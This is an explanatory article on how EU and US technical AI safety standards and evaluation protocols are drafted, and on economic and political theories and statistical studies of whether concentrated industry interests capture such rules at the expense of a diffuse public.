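# Diffuse publics and concentrated industry interests in setting technical AI safety standards

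## How a technical AI safety standard is written

A technical standard is a written specification of requirements, measurements or tests that a product or process should meet. Standards govern the thread of a screw, the strength of a bicycle helmet and the way a laboratory measures lead in paint. Committees at standards bodies, which are usually private organisations, write most of them by consensus. The best-known bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC. All four now work on artificial intelligence, and their documents matter because AI safety laws tend to give little detail. A law may require a company to manage serious risks but leave others to decide which tests the company runs, who runs them and what result counts as a pass.

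AI developers are a concentrated interest in this process because they are few and each gains or loses a great deal from a rule. The people the rule should protect are a diffuse public, a large group with a large total stake but little at stake for each person. Suppose a stricter test would cost each of five developers $20 million and spare each of 400 million people an expected loss of one dollar. The public's total stake would be four times the developers'. A developer could still save money by paying engineers and lawyers to work on the draft for a year, but hardly anyone would give up an evening to save a dollar.

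### From a legal duty to a single test

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems do sensitive work in areas such as education and justice or serve as safety components in regulated products. General-purpose models include those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and providers of the most capable ones (the companies that put them on the market) must identify and mitigate "systemic risks". Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe how the Act relies on standards and a voluntary code of practice to spell out what such duties require. They warn, based on legal analysis rather than measurement, that industry's role in writing standards and the discretion the Act leaves to providers could dilute the constraints on AI agents.

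Article 10 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage their training and testing data by practices "appropriate" to the system's purpose. As Davis and Schmidt (2025) point out in *Standardised bias?*, standards bodies will have to define what is appropriate, including how to look for bias. They object that this hands difficult moral questions to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical.

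No standard does this job yet for general-purpose models. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission has not requested one and points companies to the code of practice instead. Under the code, each company writes its own safety framework, which states which dangerous capabilities it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and how. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes, for example, one measure that requires a provider to allocate four jobs (risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance) and to describe the allocation in its framework. Another measure requires "appropriate" resources for the people who hold those jobs. The vague word therefore appears again in the code, and here the company is the first to interpret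 it.

The level below the framework is the AI evaluation, a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Companies and governments use evaluations to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. Each evaluation has a protocol, the written plan for running and scoring it.

| Link in the chain | Who writes it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Law (the AI Act) | European Parliament and Council, from a Commission proposal | Binding |
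| Harmonised standard, for high-risk systems | Committees of CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request | Voluntary, but brings a presumption of conformity once the Official Journal cites it |
| Code of practice, for general-purpose models | Outside experts whom the Commission's AI Office appointed, after consulting companies and others | Voluntary; helps a company show compliance, without the presumption |
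| Safety framework | The company | The company's own commitment, though the code requires signatories to have one, as do some US state laws |
| Evaluation protocol | The company's staff or an outside tester | Usually none of its own |

In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi argue that standards for advanced AI need more detailed technical specifications beneath them. A bicycle helmet standard, by contrast, needs little beneath it. They interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, using fairness in language models as their case, and concluded that the traditional standards bodies are too slow for the newest technical problems and should leave them to faster-moving partners. Industry consortia and government AI institutes already publish benchmarks and guidance that work much like standards. Roberts and Ziosi do not present fairness as representative, but their point about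 speed seems to apply at least as well to tests for dangerous capabilities, which developers have to revise as models improve.

### The stages of a harmonised standard

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards body writes at the European Commission's request to fill in the details of an EU law. The method dates from 1985, when the EU began to limit its product laws to "essential requirements" and leave the technical detail to standards. By October 2026, one AI Act standard had been through every stage. That standard, EN 18286, covers quality management systems for companies that provide AI.

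The Commission sent its request in May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, and amended it in 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the ten areas in which it asked for standards, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

Drafting fell to JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC that writes the European AI standards. Its experts come from industry, civil society and academia, and they join through their national standards bodies. The European Commission described its own role in its reply to an inquiry that the EU's Ombudsman opened in September 2025. Seven of its officials attend as observers without a vote. They explain the law and comment on drafts but write none of the text. Their opinion counts all the same, because the Commission decides at the end whether a standard gains legal effect. It had already ruled out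 one short cut, the existing international standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, on the ground that this standard and the Act have different concepts of risk. (ISO's management standards treat risk largely as a matter of an organisation's own objectives. The Act is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights.)

The public sees little of this stage. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, and their code of conduct bars experts from revealing other participants' identities or affiliations without consent.

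The public enquiry is the main opportunity for outsiders to contribute to a standard. For EN 18286, it ran for 12 weeks, from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. During that time, national standards bodies could vote and comment, and 17 partner and liaison organisations could comment, according to Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. These organisations included ANEC, which represents consumers, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). Individuals and firms in a member country may also comment without belonging to their national standards body, according to the ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025).

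Normally the committee revises the draft in response to comments, and the national bodies then hold a second and final vote, the Formal Vote. But by the autumn of 2025 JTC 21 had missed two deadlines, and in October CEN and CENELEC allowed drafts to skip the Formal Vote if the enquiry vote was positive. They also asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of already active experts, as the ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reported. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called the measure exceptional and temporary, and said that the enquiry stays open to everyone and that the committee will address comments on a draft that skips the vote in the next version. For a trade union or a consumer group that is a serious loss, since companies will meanwhile be following the version it wanted to change.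 EN 18286 seems to have followed the normal procedure, since its catalogue entry, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026.

Next the Commission assesses the finished text. Its checklist covers, among other things, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether another tester could reproduce the tests. The Commission can accept or reject a standard, but it cannot interfere in the technical content if the text complies with the law and the procedure. If a standard falls short, the Commission may adopt its own technical requirements, which the Act calls common specifications.

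According to Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Official Journal published the Commission's decision citing it on 14 October. The citation came about three years and five months after the request. It creates a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume a product that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that doubts this has to prove its case. A company can ignore the standard and show compliance another way, but then it must make the argument itself. Member states and the European Parliament can still object after citation, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

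EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work and sets no pass mark for dangerous capabilities. The draft standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), reached the enquiry stage only in May 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because standards were missing.

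The public's right to see this work depends on the stage it has reached. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission interprets the duty of disclosure as starting when a standard is cited, which leaves out drafts, minutes and lists of experts. On that reading, people gain a right to see the text at about the time it becomes hardest to change. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, had complained about this secrecy. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of standards meaningful, but urged it to press the standards bodies for more openness.

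### American practice

In the United States, too, private bodies write voluntary standards, and a 1995 statute requires federal agencies to use them where practical. Agencies also publish guidance. The best-known example for AI is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology issued in 2023. A company does not break federal law simply by disregarding the framework.

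An American agency that wants to bind companies generally has to make a rule by notice and comment. It publishes a proposal, anybody may respond, and the agency must answer the significant comments when it issues the final text. People harmed by the rule can challenge it in court. This process leaves a public record that researchers can compare with the changes in the text. Europe's public enquiry also takes comments, but a private committee answers them and its working papers stay closed. But governments often write private standards into law, as Roberts and Ziosi note. American agencies do this too, and it makes a private committee's text binding on everyone.

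### How details decide strictness

Suppose an evaluation asks a model to break into a protected computer network, and under the safety framework a single success means the model fails the evaluation. If the model succeeds in 2% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. That is 2% for one attempt, about 18% for ten and about 87% for a hundred, so the model will probably pass with ten attempts and probably fail with a hundred. Whoever sets the number of attempts in the protocol can therefore change the likely result without changing the law, the standard or the framework.

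A pass based on few attempts is also weak evidence. A model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail ten attempts in a row about 5% of the time. A model that succeeds about 3% of the time has roughly the same chance of failing a hundred in a row.

The wording of the threshold can matter as much. If the model fails the test only when it succeeds in more than five of a hundred attempts, the same model fails less than 2% of the time, instead of the 87% when a single success is enough to fail. An average rate makes sense where harm adds up case by case, but a single success is more worrying if an attacker can keep trying for free.

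Many other parts of a protocol work this way. Testers choose the tasks, and a set of textbook questions may miss abilities that a realistic job lasting several hours would reveal. They also choose how much help to give the model. With search tools, expert prompts or extra training, it may do things it could not do unaided, so a low score can mean only that the testers made little effort to draw out its abilities. The company may test its own model or let in outsiders, who may depend on it for both access and their fee. If the company publishes the verdict but not the number of attempts, readers cannot tell how demanding the test was.

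A developer's engineers will see the effect of such choices at once, but a voter who hears on the news that testing is now mandatory cannot. It therefore helps to ask separately whether a rule exists, how strict it is, and who writes its details. Salience, the attention voters and the press pay to an issue at a given time, may be high when a parliament votes on an AI law and close to zero two years later, when a committee or a company sets the number of attempts. The public may therefore win a law that turns out not to be strict.

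Company engineers and officials can each write a strict test or a weak one, so who writes a standard doesn't determine how strict it is either. Regulatory capture is a more serious charge than industry authorship. It means that an industry, through its own actions, consistently steers a rule away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture has to show that the text changed, in which direction, and that the industry caused the change.

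## Theory: why small groups of producers organise and when the public wins anyway

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest will not necessarily organise to pursue it, even when they are all rational and agree on what they want. Until the 1960s many political scientists had assumed that they would, which implies that the public would have the largest lobby. Most later work on industry influence builds on Olson's argument or replies to it.

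### Who gains by taking part

The argument is about collective goods, which are benefits that can't be withheld from group members who didn't help obtain them. A strict safety standard is a collective good for users because, if a consumer group wins one, every user is safer, including the millions who gave the group nothing. Each user can therefore leave the work to others, which economists call free riding.

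Olson put the condition for acting alone as a simple inequality. If V is the gain to the whole group, F the fraction of it that goes to one member and C the cost of obtaining the good, that member will pay for it alone only if F × V is greater than C. This treats success as certain once somebody has paid, and no standards committee offers that. For lobbying it makes sense to add the odds, so that a member takes part if

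*change in the chance of winning × own stake > own cost*

Suppose a committee is considering a test requirement that would be worth $5 to each of 100 million users and would cost each of five firms $40 million. The total benefit is $500 million and the total cost is $200 million, so the test is worth having. Sending a delegate to the committee costs $300,000 and shifts the odds by one percentage point in the sender's favour. One per cent of $40 million is $400,000, so a firm that sends a delegate gains $100,000 on average, whereas a user who sends one spends $300,000 for an expected benefit of five cents.

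For the users as a group, a delegate would be well worth the money. One percentage point is worth $5 million to them, and the delegate would cost each user less than a third of a cent. But somebody would have to find the users, explain the test and collect the money, which would cost far more than a third of a cent per user. Any user who refused to pay would still get the same protection.

Sending a delegate is worthwhile only for anyone with more than $30 million at risk, so each firm's decision depends on its own stake. If the same $200 million were split equally among six firms, each would have about $33 million at risk and would still gain by sending someone, but among seven the share would fall to about $29 million and no firm would gain by acting alone.

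Small groups have free riders too. Suppose a second delegate would shift the odds by only another half point. The five firms would gain $1 million together, but each would gain only $200,000, too little to cover the cost alone. Olson concluded that small groups usually get less of a collective good than would be best for them, and that the member with the most at stake tends to pay for the rest. But five firms can meet and agree to pay $60,000 each, and trade associations exist partly to make such arrangements. A hundred million users have no comparable way to meet and agree on sharing the cost.

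Large groups do sometimes organise, and Olson's explanation was that they also offer selective incentives, which are benefits that only contributors receive. The American Medical Association gave doctors journals, conferences and help with malpractice suits, and its political power was a by-product of these services. A consumer association might likewise pay for a standards expert from sales of a magazine that compares washing machines. Companies on a standards committee probably have a selective incentive too, since an engineer who attends learns early what the standard will require.

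The figures in Olson's book are mostly about who organises, and such counts can't show whether those groups win. In a congressional index of lobbying groups from the late 1940s, 825 of 1,247 organisations represented business. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members.

Olson thought that business sometimes loses. A single industry is strong on a question that concerns it alone, because it is normally the only organised force. On questions that divide the whole country, business faces trade unions and other large organisations, and business as a whole is too big a group to organise easily. The National Association of Manufacturers spent as much as $5.5 million a year on politics and still failed to stop laws it opposed. Whether to regulate AI at all looks like a national question, while the number of attempts in a test protocol looks much more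 like a matter for one industry.

The boldest reading of Olson, which Ostrom notes became known as the "zero contribution thesis", is too strong. In laboratory experiments, many people pay into a common pot even when they would earn more by keeping their money, and environmental groups have members who get little more than a newsletter in return. A safer prediction is that large groups contribute far less than their total stake would justify.

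### What the regulator gains

Olson's argument does not explain why a government would give organised producers what they ask for. According to ProMarket (2021), George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, drew on Olson to answer that question. Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) describes a kind of market in which industries obtain rules from politicians in return for votes and resources, including campaign money, help with fundraising and jobs for party workers. Voters have little reason to study any one policy because they choose between whole programmes every few years. A politician who refuses favours to ten large industries will face ten determined opponents, while the voters who benefited may never notice.

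Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry might seek subsidies, curbs on substitute products or help with fixing prices, but Stigler expected it to want protection from new rivals above all. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

Stigler's article concludes more than its evidence supports. He studied American states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. Limits were looser in states where farms had more trucks, where railway hauls were longer (trucks competed mainly on short ones) and where the roads were better. These three variables accounted for about half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This pattern is consistent with a contest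 between farmers and railways, but part of it is also consistent with governments wanting to protect weak roads. It is harder to find a public-interest reason for the rules in Texas and Louisiana, which let a truck carry twice the load if it served only one railway station and so did not compete with the trains. In a second test, on the licensing of 11 occupations, more than half of the coefficients were not statistically significant, and Stigler conceded that the results were not robust.

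A ProMarket essay written fifty years after Stigler's article lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The article has nevertheless become almost synonymous with regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that it never uses the phrase.

Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's, offered a less absolute version in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). Peltzman's regulator sets a price and wants as much political support as possible. Support rises with the industry's profits and falls as consumers pay more. Let *a* be the support that the regulator loses when the price goes up by a dollar, *b* the support gained from an extra dollar of profit, and π′(p) the extra profit that the industry makes when the price p goes up by a dollar. The regulator does best at the price where

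*b × π′(p) = a*

Since *a* and *b* are both positive, π′(p) is also positive, which means the industry would earn more at a higher price. The regulator therefore sets the price below the one a monopolist would choose. Producers get much of what they want and consumers get some protection, even though nobody in the model cares about the public interest.

The same reasoning applies to how strict a test should be. Suppose each extra round of testing costs the industry $10 million, and five successive rounds would be worth $90 million, $50 million, $30 million, $15 million and $5 million to the public. A regulator who counted every dollar equally would require four rounds. But the public may notice so little of the benefit that each dollar of it wins the regulator only a quarter as much support as a dollar saved for the industry. The regulator then requires only two rounds. If a scandal doubles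 the support won by each dollar of public benefit, the regulator adds a third.

A rule that protects the public can also favour large firms. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports that Peltzman makes this point about the American requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective, which large companies can afford much more easily than small innovators. Peltzman also argues that the costs of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 drove many smaller banks out of business. A $10 million AI evaluation would take a tenth of the yearly revenue of a developer that earns $100 million, but only a thousandth for one that earns $10 billion, so the larger developer might favour a rule requiring it.

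The political scientist James Q. Wilson set out in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) how politics differs with the spread of costs and benefits.

| Who benefits | Who pays | Wilson's term | An example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Many | Client politics | An exemption that spares developers a safety test |
| Many | A few | Entrepreneurial politics | A compulsory safety test at the developers' expense |
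| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | A dispute between developers and the firms that build products on their models over who must test |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | A tax-funded public institute that tests models |

Olson and Stigler would expect client politics. Entrepreneurial politics is harder for them to explain, because the people it benefits have not organised and the people it burdens have. Wilson argued that a skilled campaigner, journalist or politician acts on behalf of the unorganised. Ralph Nader's campaign for car safety in the 1960s is the usual example.

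An AI safety law can move from one row of the table to another. It may pass as entrepreneurial politics, but when a committee later considers dropping one expensive test, the change would benefit a few companies and increase the risk to everyone. By then the campaigner who got the law passed may be working on something else.

### Dependence on what the industry knows

A regulator who doesn't want votes, money or a later job from industry may still need its knowledge. Nolan McCarty modelled this problem mathematically in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). The work grew out of research on the financial crisis, according to the blog post *New Working Paper* (2011). In the model, a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm knows what different policies would do, but the agency can find out only by monitoring how the firm regulates itself.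 The more complex the policy, the more the model's outcome favours the firm.

In the model, a firm also puts less effort into regulating itself when the agency's goals differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will use the results against it. An AI developer that tests thoroughly and records every failure may be giving the regulator material for a stricter rule, so it may prefer to test less and know less. A hostile regulator could therefore end up with worse information than a friendly one.

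Both results depend on the agency having no other way to learn. This condition fit frontier AI reasonably well when only developers could study their models closely. It fits less well where a government institute tests models itself, although the institute may still depend on the developer for access.

Regulators can also have too much information. Wendy Wagner (2010), a law professor, calls one version of this problem information capture. In American rule-making, neither Congress nor the courts make participants filter what they send to an agency, so participants have reason to send too much. A company can afford to write a 400-page comment on a draft and to read everyone else's. A consumer group with one part-time expert could use up most of the time it has for the draft reading that comment.

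Shutting industry out would not solve the problem. Reiss (2014) objects to calling every close relationship between a regulator and an industry "capture", because industry usually has information that nobody else has and gives it more readily to a regulator it trusts. Tai (2019), in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, describes a trade-off between protecting regulators from industry and learning from it. Tai considers several designs, including the statutory hammer, a strict default rule that takes effect if the agency misses a deadline. A developer facing such a default would have reason to help finish the rule instead of delaying it.

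### How the public can win

Pepper Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, studied the rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Thousands of people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but voters rarely take an interest in the rules, so political parties and legislatures mostly did not get involved and organised managers got their way. Culpepper attributes this influence to the managers' lobbying capacity and legislators' deference, not to campaign donations. In the chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper summarises the main finding: "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

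If that is right, limits on donations would do little for the public in a standards committee, while front-page coverage might help a lot. But as the blog post *Quiet politics* (2011) notes, Culpepper measures an issue's salience relative to other political issues, so a war or a recession can lower AI's salience even if people worry about it as much as before. Businesses can also work to keep an issue dull. The evidence on takeover rules compares quiet issues with noisy ones, so it cannot show whether attention to an AI law extends to its technical annex.

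A decade later, the political climate had become much noisier. Culpepper's *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* argues that populist attacks on experts and elites can turn the usual strengths of business into weaknesses, because a chief executive's expertise and contacts now look suspicious. Quiet politics nevertheless seemed "alive and well". A government that publicly attacks big technology companies may still leave the wording of a standard to their engineers.

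Attention often comes suddenly, after a disaster or scandal that the public and officials learn about at the same time, which political scientists call a focusing event. Such an event makes organising easier, since campaigners no longer have to explain to everyone that a danger exists, and it gives politicians a reason to act before the next election. But people learn from a disaster that something went wrong, and seldom which clause in a standard would have prevented it. They will demand a ban, an inquiry or compulsory testing, but hardly anyone will demand that the tests involve a hundred attempts instead of ten. Attention then tends to fade once people see what a solution would cost or get bored, as the economist Anthony Downs argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972).

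Someone has to act when the opportunity arises, and free riding is less of a problem if that person gets a private reward for acting. A politician gains votes, and a campaigner may gain fame or a career. Political scientists call such a person a policy entrepreneur. In an appendix added to his book in 1971, Olson accepted that politicians seeking votes could win laws for consumers or farm workers who had no organisation. He insisted that organisation still made a great difference, and for technical standards this seems right. A policy entrepreneur gets most of the credit on the day the law passes and has much less to gain from sitting through the committee meetings that follow.

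Gunnar Trumbull's *Strength in Numbers* (2012) goes further and argues that organisation is not the main obstacle. Trumbull compared consumer credit, retailing, farming and pharmaceuticals in several countries and found that diffuse interests won quite often. He argues that the hard part of a policy fight is legitimacy, or persuading officials that a demand serves the public. An industry that argues only for itself starts at a disadvantage because everyone can see what it stands to gain. Activists, officials and some companies therefore form coalitions around a larger purpose, such as protection from harm or wider access to goods. Industry can do this too. A developer who opposes a test because it would delay cheap medical advice for the poor is seeking such a coalition.

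Trumbull and Olson may both be right about different decisions. Legitimacy helps most when an official has to defend a choice in public, as a minister who exempts the largest AI companies from testing will. A working group that settles for ten test attempts will probably never have to explain its choice, so it matters more who could afford to attend its meetings.

Coalitions can include partners with very different motives. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle gave the example of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. These pleased Baptists, who disapproved of drink and supplied a respectable argument for the laws, and also bootleggers, who profited from selling alcohol illegally while the shops were closed. In AI, a safety group and a developer with a large testing department might both support compulsory evaluations, even if the developer partly hopes to burden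 smaller rivals.

Such an ally may want a say in the details of the rule. After the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal-fired power stations had to remove a share of the sulphur from their emissions even if they burned low-sulphur coal from the West. Environmental groups got the cleaning equipment they had asked for, and their allies, the eastern producers of high-sulphur coal, influenced the rule and kept their customers. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981) that the country could have had cleaner air for less money.

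Divisions within business can help the public even without a formal alliance. Banks and hospitals that buy AI models may lose tens of millions of dollars if a model fails, so they, like developers, can have good reason to send a delegate, and they might well want the developer to test more. Stigler also expected organised opponents to delay or defeat an industry's requests. However, Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that firms can unite more easily around weaker rules than around barriers to entry, because weaker rules can cut costs for all of them while a barrier helps some firms and hurts others. The public can therefore expect more help when companies dispute which of them must test than when they discuss how much the test should cost.

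### What it takes to prove capture

All these theories make it easy to suspect an industry of having written its own rules, and writers have often treated that suspicion as proof. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the commission would increasingly take the railways' view as it got older. People have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only that one interested observer expected capture.

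Stigler also set a low standard of proof, writing in a later note that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". Almost any regulation leaves some firms better off than others, so this standard would let someone conclude that the firms that gained were behind almost any rule.

Carpenter and Moss propose a stricter test. Anyone who claims that an industry has captured a rule should

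1. state what the public interest requires, in a way that critics could show to be wrong;
2. show that the policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's; and
3. show that the industry meant to bring about the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Suppose company employees hold 14 of the 20 seats on a committee, and the number of attempts in a hacking test falls from a hundred to ten between two drafts. The 14 seats satisfy none of the three conditions, since the companies may have used them to write a good test or may have disagreed with one another. The lower number does make the test easier to pass, but the hundred attempts may have taken six months, and the committee may have used the time it saved for a more realistic task. To establish capture, a critic would have to explain why the new test protects people less well, and then find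 comments, minutes or witnesses to show that companies pushed for it. *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter in the same book, adds that a rule may match an industry's wishes because of ordinary representation, or because the industry and the public want the same thing on that point.

It can be hard to tell whether an industry has benefited from influencing a regulator. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* gives the hypothetical example of an industry that persuades a regulator to impose costs of billions of dollars instead of tens of billions. The industry is better off than if it had kept quiet, but worse off than with no regulation. Carpenter and Moss avoid part of this difficulty by asking how well the rule serves the public. They call capture weak if the public is still better off with the rule than without it, and strong if the public would be better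 off with no rule or an entirely new one. An AI standard that companies have watered down may therefore be worth fixing rather than repealing.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish Stigler's worry, that firms use rules to keep out rivals, from corrosive capture, in which firms weaken a rule or its enforcement. People accuse AI developers of both. The two charges need different evidence, so a critic who makes both should say which clauses keep out competitors and which excuse developers from obligations.

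The standard is demanding, and Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss real cases. In *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, written for a symposium on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, Sidney Shapiro would instead presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts the safety, health or environmental policies that regulated companies propose, because this suggests the agency is not taking a precautionary approach. Shapiro argues that industry can get such results by dominating the information that well-meaning officials see.

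The choice between these standards of proof matters for European AI committees because their working papers and members' affiliations are largely confidential. An outsider may never obtain the evidence of intent that Carpenter and Moss require. Shapiro's presumption would put the burden of proof on those who hold the records, but a committee could then be condemned for copying good company practice. It seems reasonable to treat a steady match between companies' requests and the final text as grounds for opening the records, and to speak of capture only if the records support it.

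### Five predictions

The theories disagree about how often the public wins. Taken together, they still suggest five things that researchers can check.

1. **Committees are skewed.** Companies with a large stake will fill more seats and attend more meetings than consumer groups, trade unions or small firms, especially where the work takes years. A committee on which public-interest delegates were just as numerous and active, without outside money, would count against Olson.

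2. **When salience is low, the text follows business.** Changes between drafts should match what companies asked for more often than what other participants asked for. Statistical studies of public comments can test this, provided they allow for the possibility that companies simply sent better comments.

3. **Salience moves the existence of a rule, its overall strictness and simple bans more than its details.** A voter can tell whether a government has banned a product or made testing compulsory, and a politician can take credit for it. If a wave of public concern changed sampling methods and scoring rules as much as it changed the headline duties, this prediction would be wrong.

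4. **Details drift back when attention fades.** In the invented example of testing rounds, the third round disappears once the public's dollar loses its extra weight. In practice the drift might take the form of exemptions, longer deadlines or softer guidance while the law itself stays as it was. Not every relaxation counts, because experience may show that a test was useless. Case histories are the best place to look, since they follow a rule for decades.

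5. **Exceptions need a standing expert organisation, a business ally or a public tester.** A standing organisation has already paid for its experts and can stay after the cameras leave. An ally in business has enough at stake to send its own delegate. A public tester gives the regulator knowledge that does not come from the regulated company. If the public won a technical detail and kept it for years with none of these, the theory would be missing something important.

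## Statistical studies: whose comments change the text of rules

Since the 1990s, political scientists have used the public record of American rule-making to compare what each commenter asked for with how the text of the rule changed. Their studies most directly test the prediction that the text shifts toward what businesses want when the public pays little attention.

### Comparing requests with results

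Suppose an agency proposes that AI developers run a hacking test a hundred times. A company asks for 20 attempts, a consumer group asks for 200, and the final rule requires 50. A researcher would record that the company wanted a weaker rule, that the group wanted a stricter one and that the rule became weaker. One case proves little, since the agency may have had its own reasons. With many rules, the researcher can estimate an equation such as

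*change in strictness = a + b × average business request + c × average request from everyone else*

where each request is a score for how much more or less regulation the commenter wanted. If *b* is clearly positive and *c* is close to zero, rules tend to move the way business asked, whatever other people wanted.

In one of the first studies of this kind, *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), Marissa Martino Golden read the comments on 11 rules about the environment, road safety and housing. Businesses sent most of the comments on the environmental and road safety rules, but Golden found no undue business influence on the final texts. With only 11 rules, she could easily have missed a moderate advantage for business.

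In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found such an advantage in a larger sample of more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters influenced the final rules, and they had more influence when they sent a larger share of the comments. The rules were routine and drew at most 200 comments each, so the result applies to decisions that hardly anyone outside the industry noticed, as is the case with most technical standards.

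Lobbyists can also try to change a rule after the comment period. Agencies must send significant rules to the White House's Office of Management and Budget, whose officials will meet any group that asks. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, compared the text that agencies sent to the office with the text they published after its review. Interest groups had lobbied on only 126 of the 1,526 final rules that the office reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011. Drug companies and related groups, but no public-interest groups, lobbied on one rule about ozone-depleting substances in inhalers. One of them asked for a later effective date for a common asthma drug, and the final rule allowed an extra year.

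Among the lobbied rules, the median change in text was 11%. Each additional meeting with only industry groups was associated with 2.3 percentage points more change. The estimate for meetings with only public-interest groups was larger, at about five points, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from one point less change to 11 points more. Haeder and Yackee conclude that public-interest groups do not appear to have the same influence, but their estimates are too imprecise to settle the question. They also measured how much of the text changed, not in which direction, so a rule that lost a safeguard would score the same as one that gained a safeguard of equal length.

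### From whole rules to single duties

A long rule may contain hundreds of separate duties, and an overall strictness score hides most of them. Language models have recently allowed researchers to study rules clause by clause.

In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 American agencies. They used language models to match points in the comments to provisions in the rules. Where an agency modified a provision, it took wording directly from 10.8% of the matched comments and adopted the substance of another 11.8% in its own words. For newly added provisions, the shares were 26% and 32%. Spangher and colleagues conclude that comments substantially affect rules. That seems likely, but these percentages exaggerate the effect, because the matching selects comments that resemble the final text and leaves out the many that changed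 nothing. An agency may also have planned a change before anyone suggested it.

Results from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) are less encouraging. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, extracted 12,243 obligations, such as deadlines, limits and reporting duties, from proposed EPA rules and compared them with 70,075 comments. Commenters addressed only 684 of the obligations. The agency revised 69% of those that at least five commenters had addressed and 51.5% of the rest, but within any one rulemaking the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Therefore, at least roughly nine in ten revisions were to obligations that no commenter in the sample had addressed.

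This could mean that agencies mostly revise rules for reasons of their own, such as legal advice or a White House review. But the sample may also have missed the comments that mattered most. More than half of all comments to the EPA in the period consisted only of an attached file, a format many organisations use, yet the sample contains 68,441 typed comments and just 1,634 attachments. Fan and Yao had to guess from a comment's title whether an organisation or an individual had sent it. When they used a stricter method, organisations made up the majority of commenters on only 4 of 111 heavily discussed obligations, too few for a useful comparison. The study is therefore better evidence about how few details people comment on than about whose comments change rules.

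Researchers also can't measure a comment's influence simply by counting how often an agency mentions it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) describes a study in which Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In about two-thirds of cases where agencies cited a comment, they did not change the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to protect the rule in court.

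### Mass campaigns and public attention

Advocacy groups sometimes persuade thousands of people to send the same letter to an agency. Steven Balla and colleagues identified 1,049 such campaigns on 22 EPA rules. The EPA referred more often to groups' longer, more technical comments than to the form letters. Several kinds of changes to the rules, such as changes to their effective dates, also matched the technical comments better than the form letters.

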